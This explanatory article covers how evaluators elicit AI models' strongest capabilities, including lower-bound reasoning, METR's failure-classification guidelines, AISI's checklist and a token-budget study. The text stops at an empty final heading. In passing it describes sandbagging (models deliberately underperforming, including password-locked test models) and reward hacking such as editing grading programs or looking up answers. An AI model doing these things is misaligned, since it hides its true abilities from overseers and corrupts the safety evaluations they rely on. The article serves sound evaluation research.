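# Eliciting an AI system's strongest credible capability before reporting an evaluation result

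## What elicitation is and why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation is getting a trained AI model to show what it can do. Training fixes the model's parameters, but what it achieves also depends on how people run it, including how they word the prompt, which tools they connect, and how much text they let it produce before it answers. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques, such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other's work. Companies and governments decide on safeguards partly by test scores, and a poor test setup makes a model look less capable than it is.

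Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview in two ways on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. The model scored 56.8% with only the questions and its own reasoning. It scored 64.7% when it could also search the web, run code and work with up to 3 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of the company's results.

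The difference lay in the setup, which is everything around the model in a test: prompts, tools, scaffold, budget, number of attempts, feedback and scoring rule. A scaffold, which some researchers call a harness, is the program that runs the model as an agent. It carries out the model's commands, returns the results, and shortens the history when it grows too long for the model to read at once. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and the token budget is the most text the model may read and write in one run.

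Researchers count tokens differently. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study of token budgets, counts everything the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning, but leaves out the tokens of any second model that grades the answers. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) weights tokens by price, so a token read counts for about a sixth of a token written. The choice matters a good deal for agents, which reread their own history at every step. An agent that makes ten calls, writing 1,000 tokens in each and rereading all it wrote before, writes 10,000 tokens and reads 45,000. Its run counts as 10,000 tokens if only writing is counted, 55,000 if reading is counted in full, and about 17,500 if tokens are weighted by price. Disclosure rules for evaluations have to cover the counting method, because a token budget reported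 without it could mean any of these.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model breaks into a computer during a test, the test shows that it can do so with the tools it had, and later failures don't change that. If the model fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of tokens, misused a tool, given up too soon, or held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The failure shows only that this setup did not bring out the ability.

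In practice, some agents run out of budget and others give up early. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable artifacts. A cap of 5 million tokens cut off many runs, and some agents did substantially better without it. But 39 of the 60 runs ended because the agent declared the task finished. One agent mistook a workload of millions of items for one of 49 items and quit with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) describes something similar in long hacking tasks, where agents kept stopping or judging the task impossible, while agents whose history was managed differently kept making progress. A bigger budget does little for agents that quit before using it up.

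In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mainly argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a system can do but never an upper one. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo on a test of buffer overflows, software flaws in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. In the original benchmark, the model exploited 5% of them. Another team then built a new scaffold, and the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100%, twenty times the original score, when it could try several times.

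The argument is easy to put in symbols. Fix a set of tasks, and let p(M, s) be the success rate that model M would reach in the long run under setup s. Let S be the set of all credible setups. The capability of M is then the highest of these rates:

C(M) = max p(M, s), taken over every s in S

Any single setup in S gives a rate at or below C(M), because C(M) is the maximum. The elicitation gap, C(M) − p(M, s), is how far a reported score falls below that maximum. Nobody can calculate the gap exactly, since nobody can try every setup, but an evaluator who finds a better setup learns that the gap was at least as large as the improvement. If web search belongs among the credible setups, the bare-prompt score of Claude Mythos Preview had a gap of at least 7.9 points. Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached the maximum.

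Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first broad attempt to measure such gaps in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques applied after initial training and sorted them into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning (a short further round of training). Gains on different benchmarks can't be compared directly, so they converted each one into a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute the plain model would have needed to do as well. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a second model picking the best of 100 solutions, beat a plain 175-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The larger model had taken about 26 times more compute to train, so the gain was above 26.

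Most of the techniques came out above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training. AISI's guide gives a similar range, five to twenty times. These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and took results from papers whose authors had reason to pick flattering benchmarks. A high number can also mean that extra training compute barely helps on that test. The models are also long outdated. Current measurements mostly test agents on long tasks, and McFadyen and colleagues let theirs use up to 100 million tokens per run.

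### What makes a setup credible

The maximum would mean little without some limit on S, because a setup that includes the answer key gets every model to 100%. The word "credible" therefore adds two conditions.

The success must be legitimate, meaning that the model did the task by means the task allows. The setup must also be available to the people or systems whose behaviour the evaluation is about. AISI's guide describes these actors by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. A state laboratory and a hobbyist with a subscription have different sets S, so the same model has a different capability in the hands of each. McFadyen and colleagues make the same link for budgets, treating results at high budgets as relevant to well-resourced actors and results at low budgets as relevant to how widely available an ability is.

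Evaluators sometimes go beyond what attackers can do. They may test a helpful-only version of a model, which lacks the training or filters that make it refuse requests, or fine-tune the model for the dangerous skill. Barnett and Thiergart see this as a useful margin that lasts only while nobody steals the model's weights (its trained parameters). Publishing the weights also removes the margin, because outsiders can then fine-tune the model too. Barnett and Thiergart think the resource limit fails altogether for an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

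### When a score is not a lower bound

A score is a lower bound on a system's capability when it is the true success rate under a credible setup. A reported score may be higher than the capability if it differs from the true rate or comes from a setup that isn't credible.

Memorised answers are the clearest case. If the test questions were in the training data, success shows recall, and the model may fail a new question of the same kind. With web access, a model can also look up answers during the test. In the run with tools described above, Anthropic blocked known sites that discuss the exam, had another Claude model read every transcript, and re-graded answers as wrong when a lookup was confirmed. Cheating, also called reward hacking, means raising the score by exploiting the test or breaking its rules, for instance by editing the grading program. Such a run may reveal a worrying ability,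 but not the one the test is meant to measure.

Hints are harder to judge because their realism depends on the task. In one condition, McFadyen and colleagues let the model submit up to 999 times and told it after each submission whether it was right. This is realistic enough for breaking into a server, where an intruder sees whether the attack worked, but not for a medical question, where the patient gets no such signal. Enough tries with feedback would also solve any multiple-choice question by elimination, and McFadyen and colleagues left those questions out when they ran Humanity's Last Exam.

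Even with one try, guessing inflates a score. On questions with four options, a model that can answer a share k of them and guesses at random on the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4 on average. A score of 40% then corresponds to being able to answer 20% of the questions without guessing.

Sampling noise affects every score. Suppose a model solves 24 of 40 tasks, or 60%. If the tasks are a random sample of the relevant kind of task, the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. The evidence therefore supports a lower bound of about 45%, not 60%. With 240 successes on 400 tasks, the same percentage, the lower bound rises to about 55%. Repeating the same 40 tasks ten times does not have this effect, because the repeats provide no information about other tasks.

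Picking the best of several setups tends to inflate the score. Five setups with the same true success rate of 60%, each scored on a separate sample of 40 tasks, would get different scores by chance, and the highest would average about 69%. Tuning the setup on one group of tasks (the development set) and measuring the reported score on another (the test set) avoids this error.

### Time horizon

A percentage score also depends on how hard the chosen tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a unit with more meaning outside the test, the time horizon. The paper comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates advanced models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

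To measure it, METR had professionals do the tasks against the clock and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length t, with estimates where no usable time existed. The first version had 170 tasks, mostly in software, from one second to around 30 hours. Each model tried each task about eight times. METR then fitted a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

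With natural logarithms, this equals 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes, which implies a slope close to 1, so doubling the length of a task roughly halves the odds of success.

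METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that agents typically finish them several times faster than people do. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

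The scale is uneven too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks with a flexible curve instead of a straight line in log t. It found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

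A time horizon needs even more care than a percentage when it is treated as a lower bound. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the supported floor was 75 minutes. The human task times used to calculate horizons also contain errors. In the larger task set of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are also those of people new to the work. On repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers, so a two-hour horizon may correspond to work that an insider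 would finish much faster.

METR warned in May 2026 that time-horizon values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer and others that were more open-ended, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported.

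### What the score is for

The right setup depends on how the result will be used. A developer who wants to rule out a danger has to rely on the model's failure at a task, which is weaker evidence than success, and so needs the strongest setup that the actors in question could credibly use. Davidson and colleagues add that later techniques may raise the result again, and recommend a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before the model's capability reaches a concerning level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 rules, which counted a task as passed at a 10% success rate and a warning threshold as met when the model passed half the tasks.

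Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this is enough. They accept that evaluators who are better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses could judge the risk of misuse, but they consider it extremely likely that evaluations at the time fell short of that standard. Comparing evaluators with attackers seems the right way to frame the dispute. A model's failure on a test is weak evidence by itself that it lacks a capability, and the evidence gets stronger as the effort behind the test comes to exceed what the actors of concern could muster.

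Comparing two models requires equal conditions, even if these are not the best for either model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend matched budgets over a wide range, but concede that a shared setup may still not bring out what a model can do. Kwa and colleagues ran into this conflict when OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 seemed to struggle with tools, so they somewhat changed the basic scaffold they had used for most models. The scoring rule can also change how models rank. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 ranked at or near the top where an older Claude model answered the prompts Fable 5 refused, but dropped significantly where testers scored refusals as failures.

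A forecast needs the elicitation gap to stay steady over time. If every measured horizon is half the true one, the curve is too low but the doubling time is still correct. For a similar reason, Kwa and colleagues trusted their trend, a doubling every 212 days from 2019 to early 2025, more than any single model's horizon. An unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models together. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports them, with doubling times that changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if newer models gained more than older ones from large budgets, a fixed small budget would make progress look slower than it is.

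AISI's guide suggests a different use of elicitation in forecasting, as a low-effort proxy for where capabilities may head next. Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical of evaluation-based forecasts in general, partly because a better elicitation method could bring out a dangerous ability at the same time as its expected warning signs.

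## METR's and the UK AI Security Institute's written procedures

Nobody can tell when elicitation has reached the maximum, so evaluators need a working rule for when to stop and what to do about the failures that remain. METR published one in March 2024, in guidelines for testing how well models carry out long tasks on their own. AISI published a checklist for its own researchers in July 2025.

### METR's guidelines of 2024

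METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without the evaluator doing all of that work first. It gave three reasons for not testing the model only as it stands. First, someone who steals the weights, or an employee of the developer, could modify the model. Second, users of a widely available model will try many ways of getting more out of it. Third, a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to do successfully when the evaluator actively works on the model.

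The procedure starts with basic elicitation. The evaluator fine-tunes the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal, and runs it in the best available scaffold. At a minimum, the scaffold has to let the model reason in writing before it acts, give it a command line, and handle tasks whose history is too long for the model to read at once. As a check, METR says the model should not be noticeably worse at such basics than previous-generation models. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses the one that scores highest, or runs a few and explains why the best is probably among them.

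The evaluator then runs the agent on the development set, reads the failed runs and sorts the failures into three types.

| Type | Meaning | Examples | What to do on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A fault unrelated to underlying ability, with an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks | The scaffold cuts off part of the task instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix the fault, or count the run as a success |
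| Real | A limitation with no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the run | Leave the run as a failure |
| Tradeoff | A fault that is easy to fix on one task, where the fix may cause trouble on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browsing tool misreads certain websites, each of which needs its own extra code | Treat it as spurious, or work on it only on the development set and leave what remains |

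METR lets evaluators fix spurious faults even on the test set because the fixes would help on any task. For example, making sure an agent can read its full instructions gives it no inside knowledge of the test. Code for one particular website would draw on such knowledge, since the evaluator would write it only after seeing that a test task needs that site.

Classifying the failures takes judgement. Some come from the model's habits, such as leaving the job for a human to finish. METR treats a bad habit as spurious if an attentive person without special knowledge could spot and correct it, if GPT-4 could learn to recognise it, and if it mostly errs in the same direction. Consistently underestimating the difficulty of tasks is therefore spurious, while misjudging how many tokens a plan will use, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, is a real failure. Missing knowledge is spurious if one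 line in every prompt could supply it, such as today's date, but a fact that matters for a single task is part of what the test measures. The distinctions are still not always clear. METR lists giving up on a task with plenty of budget left as spurious, but giving up too easily on one approach as a tradeoff.

The evaluator works on the most important causes of failure in the development set by improving the model or the scaffold, then runs the tasks again. The evaluator must fix every spurious failure or patch it (correct it by hand within the run). For real failures, the evaluator may stop after addressing every major type. Fixing one fault can expose another, so METR also lets the evaluator stop after addressing the five largest causes if new types keep appearing. An honest attempt to fix a real failure counts as addressing it, even if the attempt doesn't work.

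When a spurious failure occurs in the test set, the evaluator can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the run and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. An outside reviewer can check the result from the transcripts. For every run scored as a failure, the evaluator must summarize what went wrong and give one of the permitted reasons for leaving it as a failure.

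METR also lists red flags. One is a wide spread between runs of the same task. On a ten-point scale, scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 may mean that the instructions are ambiguous, that something keeps crashing, or that a high score depends on a lucky guess. Success rates should approach 100% on the easiest tasks and zero on the hardest, so frequent failures on easy tasks point to poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests overfitting, where the setup is too closely tailored to the tasks used for tuning. METR then recommends also trying a less tailored agent to see whether overfitting is lowering the test score. If the score drops significantly after researchers exclude or repeat some runs, METR treats this as evidence of gaming.

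Evaluators check the procedure by applying it to a reference model such as GPT-4 and seeing whether the score is close to what they expect. METR suggests, but does not require, also testing it on a model trained to perform below its ability unless given a password.

Finally, the researchers write a report that explains every test run that fell short of the best possible score, along with any red flags. They declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have calculated is sufficient. METR concedes that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that brings large gains within a week, so the researchers vouch only that no known approach would predictably do so. Ideally, METR would have these declarations tested later by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing the projected performance with what agents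 go on to achieve.

METR did not base any of this on experiments. It had not yet run a full evaluation under the guidelines or confirmed that the three types of failure are natural groups, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

In a companion protocol, METR recommends a computing budget for each task of at least twice what the human labour would cost, so a task that takes a $100-an-hour engineer four hours would get at least $800. An evaluator who wants to be 95% confident that a model is below a danger threshold must repeat the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below it, or else treat the model as above it. METR asks for a statistical correction for these repeated checks, because an evaluator who checks after every round and stops at the first favourable result is more likely to get that result by chance. METR intended the whole evaluation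 to be feasible for a small team in about a month, on a budget of a few million dollars.

### Why tuning and testing need separate tasks

Suppose an evaluator tries ten setups on 50 tasks, and each setup has a true success rate of 40%. The score of any one setup then has a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 6.9 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setup will score about 51%. On 50 new tasks, it would average 40%. Trying more setups increases the overestimate, and the best of a hundred would score about 57%.

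These figures assume that the setups succeed or fail independently of one another. In practice they all face the same tasks, some of which are easy or hopeless for every setup. Suppose that all ten setups always solve 10 of the tasks, never solve another 20, and have a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 20. The true success rate is still 40%, but the best of the ten scores averages about 47%. This error is smaller, but still large enough to make a useless prompt change look like an improvement.

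Overfitting, like luck, can make the development set score misleadingly high. An evaluator who reads failed runs and writes fixes for them will sometimes write a fix that helps only with those tasks. The score goes up because of a real improvement, but the improvement doesn't carry over to other tasks. A separate test set exposes both errors, provided that nobody resumes tuning after seeing the test results.

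*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tuning on the data used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends dividing the test questions into three sets. Evaluators experiment by hand on two to five questions, tune on 70–80% of the total, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final score. The guidance is mainly for tests that a program or a second model can grade. Agents are formally outside its scope, although many of the practices apply to them.

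Those proportions make the test result less precise when tasks are scarce. If a model gets 10 of 25 reserved questions right, the 95% Wilson interval is about 23% to 59%. With 30 of 75 right, it is about 30% to 51%. Someone who needs the highest lower bound the data will support therefore has reason to tune on few tasks and test on many. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions in the exploratory or tuning set typically matters, not its share of the total. METR, whose long tasks are costly to make, tunes on a small development set and tests on a larger one.

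### When credited failures inflate a score

METR's method lets evaluators count a failed run as a success if they judge the failure to be spurious. METR acknowledged that this would overestimate a model's capability if evaluators wrongly judged some failures to be spurious. The method could also underestimate capability if evaluators treated spurious failures as real, or if an easily fixable limitation never appeared as a distinct failure.

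METR later applied the three types to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. METR ran the model as a simple agent with a command line, Python and a tool for submitting answers, and had it attempt 77 tasks ten times each. Trained annotators reviewed 152 of the failed runs and picked out the most important mistake in each. METR classed 78 of these mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. It also sorted them by theme into 17 categories, of which bad reasoning (43 mistakes) and bad plans (25) were the largest. The five largest categories covered about 74% of the mistakes.

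By this count, about half the failures looked fixable. METR tried fixing ten of them, in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. Staff rewound each run to that point, sampled several new actions from the model, and chose the first one without the fault. They then let the agent continue, stepping in again whenever the fault came back. Four of the ten runs succeeded. Of the six that failed, three repeated almost the same action until the tokens ran out.

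So removing one fault often revealed another. If an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs and 25 of its failures are spurious, counting all 25 as successes gives a score of 75%. If only four in ten of those would succeed after a fix, the score should be 60%. The four-in-ten rate comes from only ten runs, though, and its Wilson interval is 17% to 69%. METR had also picked a fault that it thought would be among the easiest to fix, so runs with other spurious failures might succeed less often after a fix. One of its researchers later estimated, from experiments with earlier models, that a small amount of effort would fix about half of the failures METR calls spurious.

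The patching may also have helped the agent, since humans decided which actions to reject. METR's evidence against this is that GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, recognised the unsupported conclusion in all 20 cases METR showed it. But all 20 contained the fault, so a checker that objected to everything would have done just as well, and how often GPT-4 Turbo would reject a sound step is unknown.

METR's guidelines include some protection against overestimates. Evaluators still count real failures on the test set as failures. Developers should keep solutions to the test tasks out of the training data, and if a model has memorised a task anyway, evaluators drop it and recalculate the score. They need specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, or a high score despite poor reasoning. A surprisingly good result isn't enough by itself. Successes can also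 be spurious, for instance when a faulty grading program accepts a wrong answer. METR recommends changing and rerunning such a task only if there is a clear bug, or if new human attempts show that the task has become significantly easier.

Most of these rules restrict how evaluators may lower a score, because METR worried that a developer could explain away unwelcome successes. The rules do less to prevent evaluators from scoring too generously. METR's outside reviewer looks at runs scored as failures and might not notice a failure that someone had wrongly changed to a success.

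That bias is defensible when the purpose is to rule out a danger, since an overestimate leads only to unnecessary precautions. But a score that includes failures credited as successes is an estimate of what better elicitation might achieve, not a lower bound. Reporting the score with and without the credited runs would give readers both. Reruns after a bug fix don't raise this problem, since the agent still has to complete the task itself.

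### AISI's checklist of 2025

AISI's elicitation methods were inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks, so it was hard to apply lessons from one experiment to the next. AISI's Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising how its research groups run these experiments, and wrote the resulting practices into a checklist.

METR's guidelines are for getting one trustworthy score for one model. AISI's checklist is closer to a standard for laboratory experiments, which usually test whether a technique helps. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis, and run a pilot study. The baseline matters because a new prompt that scores 50% is no improvement if the old one would also have scored 50%. The pilot can reveal a broken tool before researchers start hundreds of runs. The checklist also covers differences between tuning and test tasks, and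 the leaking of test material into tuning.

AISI's researchers report results in a consistent format and include the negative ones. They do this to avoid duplicated effort and improve the institute's methods, but it also helps readers judge whether a setup was selected because of a lucky score. A reader who learns only that a setup scored 51% can't tell whether it was the sole attempt or the best of ten. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly asks evaluators to record what they changed at each step, why, what happened, and which settings they discarded.

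The rest of the checklist concerns what AISI calls craftsmanship. Researchers find and fix egregious failures, which seem much like METR's spurious ones, and make sure that the model uses its tools properly. They also exhaust the prompt techniques that could improve performance, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step. This requirement is more open-ended than METR's five causes, and it makes separate test data more important, because each extra prompt is another chance for one to score well by luck. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the craft as evolving norms and has set up a working group to maintain them.

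METR and AISI both call for reading the transcripts of runs. AISI usually reports the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), by AISI researchers, warns that this figure can hide both software bugs and weak elicitation. A model that fails because a program is missing from its test computer gets the same score of zero as a model that lacks the ability to do the task.

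### METR's routine in 2026

For its time-horizon measurements, METR still separates development from testing. Staff begin by setting up access to the model and learning how it behaves. With an open-source model, they have to find a company that runs it correctly and, because many of METR's tasks are private, retains no data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example by storing its parameters at lower precision or limiting how much text it can read. The Network suggests comparing a few early results with scores that the developer or others have published.

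METR's staff then do the elicitation on the small development set. They choose a scaffold, which can be a general one such as ReAct or Triframe, or a developer's coding tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. They also make any changes needed to fix the spurious failures. Then they run every task in the test set six independent times, for around 1,000 runs in total. In theory the runs take about a day, but staff often have to restart them because the infrastructure breaks down or tasks need repairs.

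After the runs finish, METR staff check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people flag others by hand, and several reviewers examine the flagged runs before METR finalizes the scores. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

Unlike the 2024 guidelines, METR's later procedure describes no step in which staff turn an agent's failure on the test set into a success. Staff still repair broken tasks and infrastructure at that stage, but they address the agent's recurring mistakes earlier, on the development set. The check for cheating can also remove successes. Both differences bring the result closer to a lower bound and make METR more likely to underestimate a model whose weaknesses didn't show up on the few development tasks.

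Elicitation may take up only a small part of those weeks. When METR tested several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, it spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each, less than for some earlier models, and said that other scaffolds might elicit the models' abilities much more effectively. It also disclosed its token budgets of 8 million per run for the two versions of DeepSeek-R1 and 2 million for the rest. Based on a preliminary analysis, METR expected that more tokens would not help substantially, except with Qwen2.5-72B, which it had trouble running at a higher budget because the connection was unreliable.

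One workday can be too little time to elicit a model's strongest capability. In September 2024, METR saw substantial improvements in the agent performance of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, after a few days of human effort. An evaluator who stopped after the first day might honestly have reported knowing of no easy improvement, even though a few more days of work would have revealed one.

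Developers usually know their own models better than an outside evaluator can in such a short time. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its test results and the model's written reasoning, but also on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and expected capabilities. OpenAI has a stake in the result, so such assertions need an outside check. METR suggested in 2024 that another team should try to beat the reported score, which would provide that check.

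## The UK AI Security Institute's study of token budgets

METR improved o1-preview's performance by spending extra days on the setup. A simpler way to raise a score is to let the model use more tokens. In a June 2026 AISI study, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this helps, testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run.

The researchers deliberately kept the methods simple and did not adapt them to individual benchmarks. The results therefore show roughly what anyone could get by paying for more tokens, and a skilled team might get more.

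### One setup for every benchmark

The main experiment used three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), the newest from March 2026. Each model attempted tasks from five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems), HealthBench (medical conversations, with grading criteria written by doctors) and Humanity's Last Exam.

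The results on hacking came from earlier AISI tests with a nearly identical setup. Ten models tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must find a hidden string of text (the flag) by breaking into a system or cracking a code. Five tried The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

In the main experiment, all models ran in the same scaffold. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, a technique called context compaction. Some of the models could read only 200,000 tokens at once, so they could not have continued for several million tokens without compaction.

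The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and after each one they received a prompt to refine it or try something different. In one condition, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended with the first fully correct answer. A run also ended when a second model judged that the last three or more answers were equivalent. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times in each condition. The hacking data came only from runs with feedback.

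### Reading a capability curve

A run with a budget of 10 million tokens also gives a result for every smaller budget. If the model first submits a correct answer after 3 million tokens, the run counts as a failure at 2 million and a success at 4 million. Averaging over all runs gives the capability curve:

S(t) = (1/n) · Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here n is the number of runs, sᵢ is the score that run i eventually gets, and κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The last factor equals 1 if κᵢ is at most t, and 0 otherwise. If three of five runs succeed, after 0.4, 3 and 8 million tokens, the curve is at 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 10 million.

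This method assumes that the model would have worked the same way on a smaller budget. In a July note on measures of capability, METR (2026) points out that this holds only if each run depends on what has already happened in it and not on what the agent expects. An agent that knows it has 1 million tokens may go straight for an answer, while one with 10 million may explore first. The curve would then be too low at 1 million, and the larger budget would seem to help more than it does. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

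To check whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope at the cap, the largest budget tested:

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from one doubling of the token budget by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, gives the gain from a tenfold increase, assuming every doubling adds the same amount. A model that scores 61.0% at 5 million tokens and 62.2% at 10 million has a slope of 1.2/0.301, or about 4 points per tenfold increase. The study treats a slope below 1 as a plateau, so this curve is still rising, and reporting only the 62.2% would understate what the model can do in the same setup with more tokens.

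By this measure, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at the token cap, as were all ten tested on the capture-the-flag tasks, even at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. The curves were flat for the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seems to have been unable to get any further, and for the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps.

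A slope of 1 is a low threshold. With 100 tasks and five runs each, it corresponds to 1.5 extra successes in 500 runs, so two late successes put a curve above it. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks, so a single late success there gives a slope of 5.5. Because a cumulative curve can never fall, one or two lucky successes near the cap can make a flat curve appear to rise.

A flat curve can also be misleading, because most runs on some benchmarks ended long before the cap. Without feedback, 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro and all runs on HealthBench ended because the model kept giving the same answer. With so few runs left at the cap, the curve had to be nearly flat there, and raising the cap in the same scaffold would have changed little. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used all 10 million tokens, so a higher cap could have made a difference. McFadyen and colleagues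 therefore describe weak gains as a property of their setup, which another scaffold might overcome.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues also compared scores at the cap with scores at the budgets typical of published evaluations. Where those budgets varied, they used the top of the range. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro limit hours or turns instead of tokens, so the team estimated from its own runs how many tokens a model would use within those limits. The last column below shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

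| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

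Scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 12 points each, but the models differed so much that the study gives margins of ±11.0 and ±10.4. One FrontierMath task accounts for 8.3 points of the score. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

TerminalBench scores rose only about 1 point because the benchmark's typical budget was already close to the cap. The gain per tenfold increase in token budget may have been almost as large as FrontierMath's, but this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on such a small increase. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench barely improved on either measure.

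The starting budget also explains an apparent conflict with AISI's July 2026 post, *More compute, more capability*. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, without specifying whether this is in percentage points or relative terms. Either way, most of the improvement must have come below McFadyen and colleagues' starting budgets of 7.3 million and 16 million tokens. An evaluator who allows 1 million tokens on these benchmarks would miss a lot of capability, and one who allows 10 million would gain little from going further, at least with this scaffold.

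### Longer tasks and steeper trends

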